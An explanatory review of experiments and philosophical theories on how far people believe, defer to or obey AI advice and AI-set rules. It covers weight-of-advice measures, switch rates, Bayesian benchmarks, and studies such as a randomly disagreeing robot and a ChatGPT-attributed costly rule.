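# How experiments test the authority and influence of AI over human decisions

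## What does it mean for an AI to have authority, and what do the theories predict?

Psychologists, economists and philosophers who study the authority of AI want to know how far people believe what an AI system tells them, or do what it tells them to do, and why. Most recent experiments use chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text and answer in ordinary prose.

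Researchers who study the authority of AI have to explain why a person would give up a correct answer after a chatbot argues against it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and recorded their answers and their confidence in each. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text chat, for up to five minutes per question. The researchers decided beforehand which answer the adviser would defend. One participant's adviser was a chatbot that defended the correct answer on the first four questions. On the fifth, it argued against the participant's correct answer, and the participant switched to the wrong one.

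The switch is easy to record but hard to interpret, because several causes could produce the same changed answer. The participant may have reasoned that an adviser who had been right four times was probably right again, or may have stopped thinking about the question and let the chatbot decide. They may have been swayed by the chatbot's confident manner, felt vaguely that they ought to go along with the system, or simply found the argument convincing. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to change something about the situation and see whether people still switch.

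### The terms

*Influence* is any change that another person or system causes in someone's belief or choice. *Persuasion* is influence through a message meant to change a belief or choice. The chatbot above used persuasion, because the researchers had instructed it to argue for one answer. A satnav that sends a driver down a different road influences the driver without making an argument.

*Reliance* is how far a person's final decision depends, for whatever reason, on the advice they received. When the advice is a number, researchers often measure reliance as the *weight of advice*, which is how far the person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two.

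*Deference* means adopting a source's view because the source holds it, not because its reasons are convincing. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) gives the example of a physicist who teaches that matter has more than four phases. Listeners believe this without checking because the physicist seems to know. By contrast, a friend might talk you out of buying a downhill mountain bike by reminding you that you only wanted something for a flat, paved five-mile ride to work. The friend has no special authority on bikes, but you can see the point for yourself. Real cases often mix the two, and the paper calls deference partial when the source's word is one reason among several. Some philosophers use "deference" only for cases where the source's word overrides everything else, which makes it much rarer.

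A source has *epistemic authority* when its standing leads people to believe what it says, and *practical authority* when its standing leads people to do what it tells them to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) entry calls the epistemic kind "theoretical" and gives a doctor's diagnosis as an example. A legal speed limit is an example of practical authority. A source can have one kind without the other. For example, many people believe a weather app's forecast without feeling that the app has ordered them to carry an umbrella.

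Political philosophers also distinguish authority in fact from authority by right. A state has *de facto* authority if it keeps order and people generally obey it, many of them because they think it has the right to rule. It has authority by right if it actually has that right. Experiments can detect only de facto authority. They can show that most participants follow an AI's instruction, but not whether they should.

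### Can an AI hold authority at all?

Whether an AI can have authority depends on how authority is defined, and philosophers disagree about the definition. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) starts from an account by Christoph Jäger. Jäger holds that a source is an epistemic authority for a person in some domain if the person correctly believes that the source is able and prepared to help them reach the truth there, because it is in a much better position to do so. Other accounts require an authority to have beliefs and to communicate its reasons, and many people would deny that current AI systems do. Lange responds that some AI systems already seem to serve as epistemic authorities, which he counts as a reason to reject the accounts that require beliefs.

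The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, whose 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* shaped much of this debate, requires even less of an authority. According to Baril's review of the book, she counts even thermometers and GPS devices as authorities. By contrast, *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine epistemic expertise, however accurate their predictions. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) answer a related objection by saying that comparing AI with experts is meant to show only that AI is a potential source of epistemic authority and trust.

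Practical authority is harder to attribute to an AI. Himma (2024), in *The Nature of Authority*, holds that authoritative instructions by their nature come from personal beings, so a chatbot cannot give one unless it is a personal being. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, requires that the authority tell someone to do something. Someone who copies a neighbour's gardening techniques is not obeying the neighbour, who has given no instruction. By that standard, a thermometer reading is not a directive either, while a chatbot's "do this first" at least has the outward form of one.

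Experimenters don't have to resolve this dispute first, because people can treat a system as an authority whether or not it is one. The dispute still suggests that, if ordinary people share Himma's intuition, they will follow a rule more readily when they think a person made it.

### Evidence, or a replacement for evidence

The simplest explanation is that people treat the AI's statement as one more piece of evidence. The philosophers Jennifer Lackey, Katherine Dormandy, Trent Dougherty and Jäger defend versions of this as the right way to treat experts, and the literature calls it the total evidence view. Worsnip points out in *Deference to Experts* that a reliable source's assertion is evidence for what it asserts, even for a listener who knows nothing else about the matter.

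Probability theory specifies how much advice should change a person's mind. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a person is 70% sure of A. An adviser who is right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the person's, says B. The adviser is four times as likely to say B if B is true (0.8) as if A is true (0.2), so the odds on B rise from 30:70 to 120:70. The person should now be about 63% sure of B and switch answers. If they had started out 95% sure of A, the same advice would have made them only about 17% sure of B, and they should have kept their answer. An adviser who is right half the time should not change anyone's confidence, and one who is reliably wrong should move people towards the opposite answer.

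The idea of pre-emption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who asked in *The Problem of Authority* what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, quotes Raz's central thought, that authority "removes the decision from one person to another". For Raz, an authority's directive replaces at least some of the considerations a person would otherwise weigh, rather than being added to them. He thinks this is normally justified when people would do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, if they followed the authority than if they tried to act on those reasons directly.

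Zagzebski extended the idea from action to belief. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she says she aims to defend the rationality of belief on authority against the modern assumption that the ultimate authority over the self is the self. In her view, an authority's belief gives a person a reason to believe the same thing, and this reason replaces the person's other reasons. It doesn't depend on the content of the belief, so if the authority had believed the opposite, the person would have had reason to believe the opposite. The person still knows the other reasons. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, illustrates this with Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light. The driver knows that they are in a hurry and that a ticket would be expensive, but if they accept the authority of the law, they don't weigh those things when deciding whether to stop.

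Raz's argument for replacing your own judgment with an adviser's is known as the track-record argument. Suppose you are wrong more often than the adviser, and you make up your own mind first, then give the adviser's answer some extra weight. When the extra weight makes you switch to the adviser's answer, your error rate falls to the adviser's. When you keep your own answer, it stays at your own, higher rate. You match the adviser's error rate only if you replace your judgment completely. Zagzebski adds a finding about a lamp that flashes green 75% of the time. People asked to predict the colour guess green about 75% of the time, while rats choose green every time. The rats are right 75% of the time, but the people, if their guesses are otherwise random, are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

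Raz's argument depends on the assumption that no other relevant information is available. In the example above, the person's 95% confidence was itself relevant information, and if it was well founded, they would have lost accuracy by deferring. Worsnip notes that a defender of pre-emption could reply that people are prone to overconfidence, so those who try to give their own view a little weight may give it too much, and complete deference may be the best policy they can carry out. The disagreement is therefore partly about how well people know when they are right, which researchers can measure.

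Lackey also objects that pre-emption can make it rational to believe outrageous claims. If I take a church pastor to be a moral authority and he tells me that women are morally inferior to men, pre-emption stops me from weighing anything I know to the contrary, so believing him becomes rational. *Preemptive Authority* replies that the view can let a layperson reject some, but not all, outrageous expert judgments, and that some judgments that sound outrageous are true. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) considers a case in which the person already agrees with the authority, perhaps for the same reasons, and finds it problematic that the person should then have to replace those reasons.

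Lange thinks that AI makes the old objections worse. Users may assume that an impressive system has already taken their own reasons into account, and the system shows no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn them otherwise. His alternative is a total evidence view with four triggers for withholding deference:

- the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself;
- there are signs of bias or recurring error;
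- a comparably reliable source disagrees;
- the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

In all other cases the user defers. Experimenters therefore cannot tell a follower of Lange from a follower of Zagzebski when none of the triggers is present, because both end up with the same answer. Both views also concern what people ought to do. Using either one to predict what people actually do requires a further assumption, and people might fit neither.

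### Cues, rules and reasons

Psychologists explain the influence of a source partly by how closely people examine a message. In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model (1986), people take a central route, in which they examine the arguments, when the issue matters to them and they have attention to spare. Any resulting change of attitude tends to be more stable. Otherwise they take a peripheral route and rely on shortcuts. Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model (1980) makes a similar distinction. Cues about the source, such as apparent expertise, carry more weight when people's processing is constrained, according to the summary by Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*.

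With a chatbot, the cue might be the words "AI assistant" at the top of the screen, a confident tone, or the length of its answer. Relying on such cues overlaps with weighing evidence, since expertise is evidence. But a cue can influence people even when it has nothing to do with accuracy, and it should influence them more when they are tired, hurried or uninterested. Jones and colleagues drew a less obvious prediction from the same theory. A chatbot that has been wrong before might make people think harder, in which case true arguments should become more persuasive relative to false ones.

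Obedience is different because a person can obey without believing anything new. In Stanley Milgram's classic 1963 study, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, and many went on doing so. Current work uses much milder tasks. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, use a framework called CRISP, which explains compliance (C) by respect for rules (R), incentives (I), social expectations (S) and social preferences (P), meaning concern for how others fare. If following a rule costs money and breaking it hurts nobody, people have an incentive to break it, and concern for others gives them no reason to follow it. Anyone who still complies must do so out of respect for the rule, or because they expect others to comply or to disapprove of those who do not. Suri and colleagues also warn that trusting an AI is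 not the same as feeling obliged to obey it, since someone can find its recommendations useful without thinking it entitled to prescribe anything.

The remaining possibility is that the reasons themselves convince people. The contrast with deference comes from the philosophy of moral testimony, where Alison Hills and others have argued that taking a moral view purely on someone's word stunts moral growth. When people change their minds because they have evaluated the reasons, it doesn't matter who gave them. Even a liar can make a good argument, and a listener who sees that it is good can rationally accept it. Landes and colleagues care about the distinction because users may come to understand more if chatbots convince them with good moral reasons, but may get worse at judging for themselves if they merely defer.

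### What each explanation predicts

Researchers can vary four things fairly easily. They can change the *source label*, which is what they tell participants about who or what produced a message. They can give good reasons, bad reasons or none. They can change the adviser's *track record*, which is the right and wrong answers a participant has already seen from it. And they can give participants stronger or weaker evidence of their own. In Worsnip's terms, a label conveys a source's status and a track record conveys its reliability, and a source can have either without the other.

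| Explanation | Change the source label | Change the reasons | Change the track record | Change the person's own evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing as evidence | Matters if people think one source more reliable | Good reasons help, but a bare answer from a reliable source still moves people | Large effect | Large effect: people with strong evidence move less |
| Pre-emption | Matters if only one label marks an accepted authority | Little effect | Decides whether the source counts as an authority; small differences beyond that hardly matter | Little effect once the source counts as an authority |
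| Source cues | Matters most when people are thinking least | Quality matters only when people think hard; length or polish may do otherwise | Matters as a sign of expertise | Matters more when people think hard |
| Respect for rules | Matters if people think only some sources may set rules | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect, even if the person sees no point in the rule |
| Conviction by reasons | No effect | Large effect: a bare answer should barely move anyone | No effect while the reasons stay the same | Large effect: knowledge helps people to test the reasons |

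A single result rarely shows which theory is right. For example, conviction by reasons predicts that people will follow advice equally whether it is labelled as coming from an AI or a human. Weighing evidence predicts the same if people think the two equally reliable, as does respect for rules if people grant both the same standing. An effect of track record is consistent with three rows of the table. When absurd reasons fail to persuade, people may be judging the reasons themselves, or they may be taking the absurdity as a sign that the system is broken, which is a way of weighing the source.

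The last column best separates weighing from pre-emption, at least for people who already accept the adviser as an authority. In that test, experimenters keep the adviser the same and give some participants better evidence of their own. As Worsnip notes, checking a source's track record requires some independent way of knowing the truth, and a person who has that hardly needs the source. Experimenters get round this by revealing the correct answer after each round. Jones and colleagues did so in only some conditions, because people outside the laboratory often never learn the correct answer.

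### The vocabulary of experiments

*Random assignment* means that chance decides which version of the experiment each participant gets. People who choose to consult a chatbot may differ from people who do not. Random assignment removes such differences between groups on average, though some can still remain in a small sample. Dalmiere and colleagues randomly divided 835 people in the United States into five groups and had them read texts on ten political questions, such as whether to keep the penny. Four groups read arguments from AI models, and the fifth read neutral text.

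That fifth group is a *control group*, which does not get the treatment under study. Researchers need one because people's answers drift between a first and a second asking even when nobody tries to persuade them. They also have to choose what the control group gets instead. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared people who discussed a donation with a chatbot, people who discussed it with another person, and people who received no advice. Including a human adviser lets the researchers test whether AI advice affects people differently from human advice, and including a group without advice lets them test whether advice has any effect.

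The *actual effect* of a message is the difference in outcomes between people randomly assigned to receive it and people randomly assigned not to. Researchers often use two easier measures instead. *Perceived persuasiveness* is how convincing people say a message is or would be, and *felt influence* is how much people say it changed their own view. Either can be high even when the message has no actual effect.

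Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert results into *standard deviation (SD) effects*, which express a difference as a fraction of the usual spread of people's answers. If answers on a 100-point scale typically differ from the average by about 20 points, an effect of 0.30 SD is 6 points. Dalmiere and colleagues found a 0.30 SD effect when they compared a model they had trained on persuasive arguments with the same model before that training. GPT-4's texts differed from the neutral text by −0.01 SD, which is almost no difference.

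A *confidence interval* is a range around an estimate that shows how much chance could have shifted it. A 95% interval comes from a method whose ranges would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. With five groups of similar size, a rough interval around the GPT-4 figure runs from about −0.2 to +0.2 SD. The result rules out a large effect of GPT-4 on these readers, but not a small one.

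*Preregistration* means that researchers record their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data, so that they cannot later present a flattering comparison as the one they planned. It is especially useful when explanations compete. Before their second study, Landes and colleagues wrote down which pattern of results would indicate that people were responding to the adviser's quality, which would indicate that they were responding to the advice's content, and which would mean that the advice had persuaded no one.

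An *intention-to-treat effect* is the average effect on everyone assigned to a treatment, including those who never received it. Suppose a study offers people a chatbot and half of them open it. If the chatbot shifts those who use it by 10 points and has no effect on the rest, the intention-to-treat effect is 5 points. Dropping the people who never opened it would give a larger estimate but lose the benefit of random assignment, because people who choose to open a chatbot may already be easier to influence.

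## How is the effect of AI advice on a decision measured?

Many researchers who study AI advice use the *judge-advisor design*, a method from psychology that goes back to work by Sniezek and Buckley in 1995. A participant, the "judge", first answers a question alone. The participant then sees an adviser's answer to the same question and either keeps or revises the first answer.

*Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) describes a typical experiment. Yaniv and Kleinberger asked undergraduates for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the discovery of the Dead Sea Scrolls. The students gave an estimate, saw another estimate as advice, and then gave a final estimate. They earned a small bonus for each answer that was more accurate than average.

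When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a participant first says 40, sees the advice 60 and ends at 50, the weight given to the advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. The weight is 0 if the participant keeps the first answer and 1 if they adopt the adviser's. According to Løhre and Halkjelsvik, the average weight in a recent meta-analysis was 0.39. Their own data came from a Norwegian television game show with prizes of up to about $10,000, where contestants could ask relatives, celebrities or their home town for an estimate, and the average was 0.58. The higher stakes may explain the difference, but the contestants also chose when to ask, and people who ask for advice probably want it more than students who get it unasked.

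Weights tend to cluster at 0, 0.5 and 1, because many people keep their own answer, split the difference or adopt the adviser's answer. An average of 0.39 could come from a group in which everyone moves about 39% of the way toward the advice, or from one in which 39% of people copy the adviser and the rest ignore it. The first group looks more like people weighing evidence, while some members of the second might be deferring completely, so researchers need the whole distribution to tell the theories apart.

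### Where the formula breaks down

If the advice equals the first answer, the formula divides by zero and the researcher has to drop the case. This leaves out one effect of advice, since people can become more confident when it agrees with them.

Another problem is that advice close to the first answer can produce extreme weights. If a participant says 40, sees 42 and ends at 45, the weight is 2.5, which counts as much in an average as five people who each moved halfway to the advice. Someone who sees 42 and drops from 40 to 38 gets a weight of −1. Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite an estimate that perhaps less than 5% of weights fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but a few extreme ones can still shift an average.

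Researchers often deal with this by counting any weight above 1 as 1 and any weight below 0 as 0, and they may discard cases where the advice was very close to the participant's first estimate. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made forecasts and then saw a recommendation. When gaps under five units were dropped and weights were cut off at 0 and 1, the average weight was 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. A model fitted to all the forecasts gave 0.55 for both. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's 0.55 ran from 0.36 to 0.70, so the two methods don't contradict each other. But a reader who compared 0.41 from one experiment with 0.55 from another could easily mistake a difference in calculation for a difference between advisers.

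Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, argue that ratio formulas pose several measurement problems and recommend a regression instead. The researcher fits a statistical model that predicts final answers from first answers and advice, and estimates the weight of the advice from that model. This avoids dividing by the gap between the first answer and the advice, and the researcher can still estimate a separate weight for each person.

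### Yes-or-no choices and attitudes

When people choose between separate options, such as "yes" and "no", they can't move partway toward the advice. For these choices, researchers use the *switch rate*, which is how often people change to the adviser's answer when it differs from their own. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance in essentially this way, as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree.

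The switch rate includes only questions on which the participant and the AI initially disagree, because counting all matching final answers would overstate the AI's influence. Suppose they start with the same answer on 60 of 100 questions, and the participant switches to the AI's answer on 10 of the other 40. The switch rate is 25%. The participant's final answers match the AI's on 70 questions, but 60 of those answers already matched before the advice.

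A switch rate misses changes in confidence that don't change the answer, such as going from 90% sure of "yes" to 55% sure. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) therefore also measured confidence. Participants made yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale before and after they saw advice from AI models that were right 70% of the time.

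Questions of opinion need a different measure. A participant might rate their support for a policy at 40 out of 100, read a chatbot's argument for it, and then give 50. The argument did not recommend a number, so researchers cannot divide the change by the gap between the first rating and the advice. They report the ten-point change itself or convert it into standard deviations. People near the end of the scale have little room to move, since someone who starts at 95 can rise by only five points.

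All these designs ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, which could itself change what they do. They might stick to an answer because they have committed to it, or think harder than they otherwise would. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with predictions of whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation along with the question, and others had to answer first. Guo and colleagues, who reanalysed the data, report that Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. This is mildly reassuring, but the groups could still have relied on the AI to different degrees.

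### Second looks

People may change their answer on a second look even without advice, for example because they misread the question or were guessing. If 25% of people switch to an AI's answer after seeing it, and 10% of similar people switch to that answer when asked again without advice, the advice accounts for only 15 of the 25 percentage points.

The weight of advice has the same weakness. If a participant says 40, thinks again and says 46, and the adviser would have said 60, the formula gives a weight of 0.3 to advice that the participant never saw. The problem is worst when the advice is good, because participants who move closer to the truth on second thoughts also move closer to the advice. Researchers can correct for this with a control group that answers twice without advice. They can measure how far this group moved towards the advice it would have received, and subtract that from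 the movement of the participants who saw the advice.

A group without advice can also change how researchers interpret a comparison between advisers. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, final donations did not differ between people advised by a chatbot, people advised by a human and people given no advice. The researchers therefore had no sign that either adviser had changed what people gave. Without the no-advice group, the same result could have meant that both advisers were equally influential.

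### How far should people move?

When people give their own estimate more weight than the advice, psychologists call it "egocentric discounting" and usually treat it as a mistake. It generally is a mistake when the two people are equally accurate, because the average of their estimates will usually be closer to the truth. But an AI may be much more or much less accurate than the person it advises, and then the best weight to give its advice is no longer 0.5.

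Suppose that the human's errors and the AI's errors both average out to zero, and that neither helps to predict the other. Write H for the standard deviation of the human's errors, A for the AI's, and w for the weight on the advice. The variance of the final answer's error is then

(1 − w)² × H² + w² × A²

and it is smallest when

w = H² / (H² + A²).

If the human's error SD is 10 and the AI's is 5, the best weight on the AI's advice is 100/125 = 0.8. If the AI's SD is 20, the best weight is 100/500 = 0.2. A participant who always averages the two estimates therefore moves too little toward the advice in the first case and too far in the second. Averaging gives an error SD of about 5.6 in the first case, which is worse than copying the AI (5), and about 11.2 in the second, which is worse than ignoring the advice (10).

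People give somewhat more weight to advice when they have reason to think it is good. In the meta-analysis that Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite, the average weight was 0.48 for such advice and 0.32 for advice that participants had reason to think was poor.

These weights are correct only if the human's and the AI's errors are independent. If the two tend to err in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.5, the best weight rises from 0.8 to 1 in the first example and falls from 0.2 to 0 in the second, so the less accurate of the two adds nothing. Such correlations are plausible for chatbots, which may have learned misconceptions from the same texts as their users. An experimenter therefore can't work out the best weight from each party's accuracy alone.

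For yes-or-no choices, many researchers call reliance appropriate when people accept the AI's correct answers and reject its wrong ones. Guo and colleagues point out that this leads to contradictions. When people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. Yet researchers often find that most of the points people lost came from accepting wrong answers, which counts as relying on it too much.

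Researchers can measure how often people follow the AI separately from how well they choose when to follow it. Suppose a participant and an AI disagree on 20 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 12 of them. A participant who switches to the AI's answer on exactly those 12 gets all 20 right. One who switches on 12 questions chosen at random has the same switch rate but can expect to get about 10 right, fewer than the 12 they would get by following the AI every time.

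Participants cannot be expected to always choose correctly between their own answer and the AI's, because they would need to know the right answers. Guo and colleagues therefore use a *rational benchmark*, the highest expected score from choosing between the two using the information available. They then calculate the highest expected score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the participants did. The difference between these two scores is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little. Any gap between the second score and the participants' actual score is the loss from following the AI on the wrong questions.

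They applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who had suspected that an AI's explanations made people rely on it too much. Participants answered questions from the American law school admission test with the AI's help. They did follow it somewhat too often, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions, which a general warning to trust the AI less would not have fixed.

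### A robot that answered at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used the judge-advisor design in a simulation of drone warfare. Participants saw a series of eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked as enemies and four as civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant said whether it had been an enemy or an ally. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. Each participant did this 12 times. The robot disagreed at random half the time, whether or not the participant was right.

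In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their answer in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people, they did so in 67.3%. When the robot agreed, they reversed in only 1.2% of cases in the first experiment and 2.2% in the second. Disagreement lowered accuracy in the first experiment, where 72.1% of initial answers were right but only 53.8% of final answers given after a disagreement were. A UC Merced news release, *Study* (2024), reported that about two-thirds of people let the robot change their minds, but the paper's figure is a share of disagreements, not of people, and each person had several.

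Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people have a strong tendency to trust unreliable AI too much, but whether the participants made a mistake depends on what they could have known. The robot told them it could process images and was fallible. Nobody told them its answers were random, and they never found out which answers were right. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 on average, and their own 2.85. Someone who believes the robot is better at the task, and is unsure what they saw, has good reason to switch to its answer.

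Holbrook and colleagues reply that participants might have inferred that the robot was faulty from how often it disagreed. This is a fair point, but the clue was weak. If someone is right 72% of the time and a robot with independent errors is right 90% of the time, they will disagree on about 4 trials out of 12. The random robot disagreed on about 6. To notice the difference, participants would have needed to know their own accuracy. Someone who thinks they are guessing should expect any robot, even a perfect one, to disagree with them half the time.

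The experiment shows that a robot can lead people to reverse a decision, and make a worse one, merely by disagreeing. It does not show that the participants reasoned badly, or why they switched. People who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed more often, which Holbrook and colleagues take as a sign that they trusted its competence and were not simply deferring to it as an authority. But participants rated the robot after the task, so some may have called it intelligent to make sense of having switched. The robot also spoke from a script and could not argue its case, so the figures are a poor guide to how people treat current chatbots.

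### What participants must be told

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, turn this complaint into a general rule. (They published the work in 2025 under the blunter title *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*.) Researchers may call a decision flawed only if a perfectly rational participant could have found the best decision from the information provided. That means telling participants:

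- which answers or actions they can choose;
- which states of the world are possible, for example that a flight is late or on time;
- how the researchers will score each choice in each state;
- how likely each state is to begin with and how the AI's advice relates to it, unless the advice already gives the probability of each state.

People easily overlook the last item. Hullman and colleagues imagine a study in which participants decide whether to book flights with the help of an AI that predicts delays. The participants know that the AI is right 80% of the time, but not how common delays are. Suppose that it is equally accurate for late and punctual flights. If half of all flights run late, a predicted delay has an 80% chance of happening. If one in ten does, the chance is only about 31%, and a participant who loses as much by booking a late flight as by passing up a punctual one should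 book despite the warning. Without knowing how common delays are, participants can't work out what to do, so researchers can't fairly accuse them of following the AI too often.

Hullman and colleagues checked 46 published studies of decisions made with AI. The rule applied to 39 of them, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one version of the experiment, and only 7 scored answers the same way they rewarded participants.

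Hullman and colleagues defend telling participants how accurate an AI is against the objection that this is unrealistic because people outside the laboratory rarely know. They answer that those people still have goals and beliefs, and that an experimenter who doesn't specify these for participants can't know which problem each one was trying to solve. They also accept that a less fully specified experiment can be useful. If researchers randomly give some people an AI's advice and those people turn out more accurate, the researchers can conclude that the advice caused the difference, but not that the people without it decided badly.

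People may not read or understand the information they are given, so any test of whether they use advice well partly tests whether they understood the instructions.

### Paying people for accurate beliefs

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, July 2026) came much closer to this standard. (The DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the AI's recommendations.) In its experiment, 377 people in the United States each saw 160 photographs of faces and estimated how likely it was that the person pictured was over 21. They then saw either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21" from an "AI Assistant" and could revise their estimate. One randomly chosen answer set each participant's chance of winning a $6 bonus, under a rule that gave them the best chance if they reported what they really believed.

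Participants were right 61.8% of the time before the advice and 66.2% after it, counting any probability above 50% as a judgment of "over 21". The AI was right 76.3% of the time, so most participants would have done better to copy it. Participants left their probability unchanged in 78.6% of rounds. The experiment had no group without advice, so participants may have made some of the revisions because they had second thoughts. About one revision in eleven moved away from the AI's recommendation, and the advice is unlikely to have caused those.

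The researchers compared these revisions with Bayes' rule, which specifies how much new evidence should change someone's odds. The AI classified 82.5% of the people who were over 21 as "over 21", along with 30% of those who were not. An "over 21" answer should therefore multiply a participant's odds that the person is over 21 by 2.75, which raises a belief of 50% to about 73%. Kovach and colleagues estimated the weight participants gave the advice at 0.51, where 1 means they used it in full. At that weight, a participant who starts at 50% would reach only about 63%, ignoring a slight general lean towards "over 21". By this benchmark, participants gave the AI too little weight, whereas Holbrook and colleagues concluded that people gave their robot too much.

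Half the participants had received the AI's accuracy figures, including how often it was right about people over and under 21. They revised their beliefs in much the same way as the other half, so not knowing the figures doesn't explain the low weight participants gave the AI's advice. When asked afterwards, both groups estimated the AI's accuracy at a little under 70%, close to the true figure.

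Even so, the benchmark holds only if, among faces of the same true age, the AI's errors are unrelated to the participants' own. If the AI misjudges the same faces that people misjudge, its agreement with them is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, and so is its disagreement with someone who is right for good reasons. Participants could not know how well the AI performed on the kind of face they were judging. Kovach and colleagues acknowledge that without this assumption almost any revision could be rational, because some pattern of shared errors would justify it.

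Participants who had sounded most certain were an exception, because they overreacted to the AI by a large margin. Under Bayes' rule, someone who is completely certain should not move at all, and someone who is nearly certain should usually move only a little. But those who had put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less, and then heard the AI say "over 21", went from an average of 2.5% to 31.8%, while the benchmark would have taken them to less than 7%. People who had leaned only slightly against the AI moved by about 8 points. The overall figure of 0.51 does not show the overreaction in the most certain group.

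Kovach and colleagues found that a simpler rule fits the data better. People keep their belief when the AI agrees with the way they lean, and otherwise move a bit over halfway towards 50%. This counts against the idea that people weigh advice as evidence, because then those with strong evidence of their own would move less. But a confident answer doesn't necessarily reflect strong evidence. Participants typically took about four seconds to give their first answer, so an extreme slider setting may have been little more than a quick guess.

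## Do people obey rules set by an AI or defer to its predictions?

An AI adviser's answer is also evidence, so researchers can't easily tell whether someone who follows it is obeying the AI or reasoning from its answer. In 2026, two groups of researchers avoided this problem by giving participants no advice or arguments. In one experiment, participants learned that ChatGPT had chosen a rule, and following the rule cost them money. In the other, participants learned that an AI had predicted their choice, but not what it had predicted.

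### A rule that costs money to follow

Suri and colleagues recruited 977 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant saw 20 coins on a screen, worth 10 cents each. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a "Stop" button, and the participant kept whatever was left. The screen also showed a minus sign that would change to a plus at some point. The rule in the instructions was to press the button after the sign had changed. The sign changed after 12 seconds, so anyone who followed the rule gave up at least $1.20 of a possible $2.

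The researchers had removed the usual reasons for obeying. Nobody punished participants who broke the rule, and breaking it hurt no one. Breaking it didn't save time, because everyone had to wait until the 20 seconds were over. Each participant received a bonus for only one of four tasks, chosen at random, so if all four were equally likely, following the rule cost only about 30 cents on average.

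Roughly half the participants read that "the artificial intelligence ChatGPT" had chosen the rule, and the others read that "a US Prolific user" had. Participants had to correctly answer a question about who chose the rule before they could start. ChatGPT's rule was followed by 64.3% of those given it, and the human's by 63.9%, although Suri and colleagues had predicted in their preregistration that more people would follow the human's.

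### How to read a null result

Researchers call this a null result, meaning that they found no clear difference between the groups. A null result can mean that the label has no effect, or that the study was too small to detect one. The confidence interval shows which effects are still plausible. With 487 people in one group, 490 in the other and about 64% complying in both, the standard error of the difference is

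√(0.64 × 0.36 × (1/487 + 1/490)) ≈ 0.031,

or 3.1 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from about −6 to +6 points. It is therefore unlikely that attributing the rule to ChatGPT lowers compliance by 10 points, as it might if most people thought that only a person can give orders. A loss or gain of 3 or 4 points remains quite possible.

Suri and colleagues also ran an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. They set that threshold at 6.7 points. The 90% interval, which is the usual one for this test, fell entirely between −6.7 and 6.7 points, so they called the difference negligible.

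The limit comes from an earlier experiment with the same task. Suri, Gächter and colleagues (2026), in *The resilience of rule compliance in a polarized society*, tested 8,340 Americans around the 2024 presidential election. The rule was followed by 57.8% of participants when the instructions did not say who had chosen it, and by 53.1% when the instructions said another Prolific user had. The researchers attribute this gap of 4.65 points to the influence of the experimenter, who participants presumably assumed had chosen the rule when no one else was named. The 90% interval for the gap ran from 2.6 to 6.7 points, and the researchers used its upper end as the smallest difference that matters. They argue that 6.7 points is small because compliance in similar experiments already varies from 58% to 65%.

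A limit of 6.7 points is generous. A simple calculation from the two compliance rates gives a 90% interval of about −4.7 to +5.4 points for the difference between ChatGPT and a human. This interval falls within ±6.7 points but not within ±4.65, the best estimate of the experimenter's influence in the election study. The ChatGPT label could therefore have an effect as large as that estimate.

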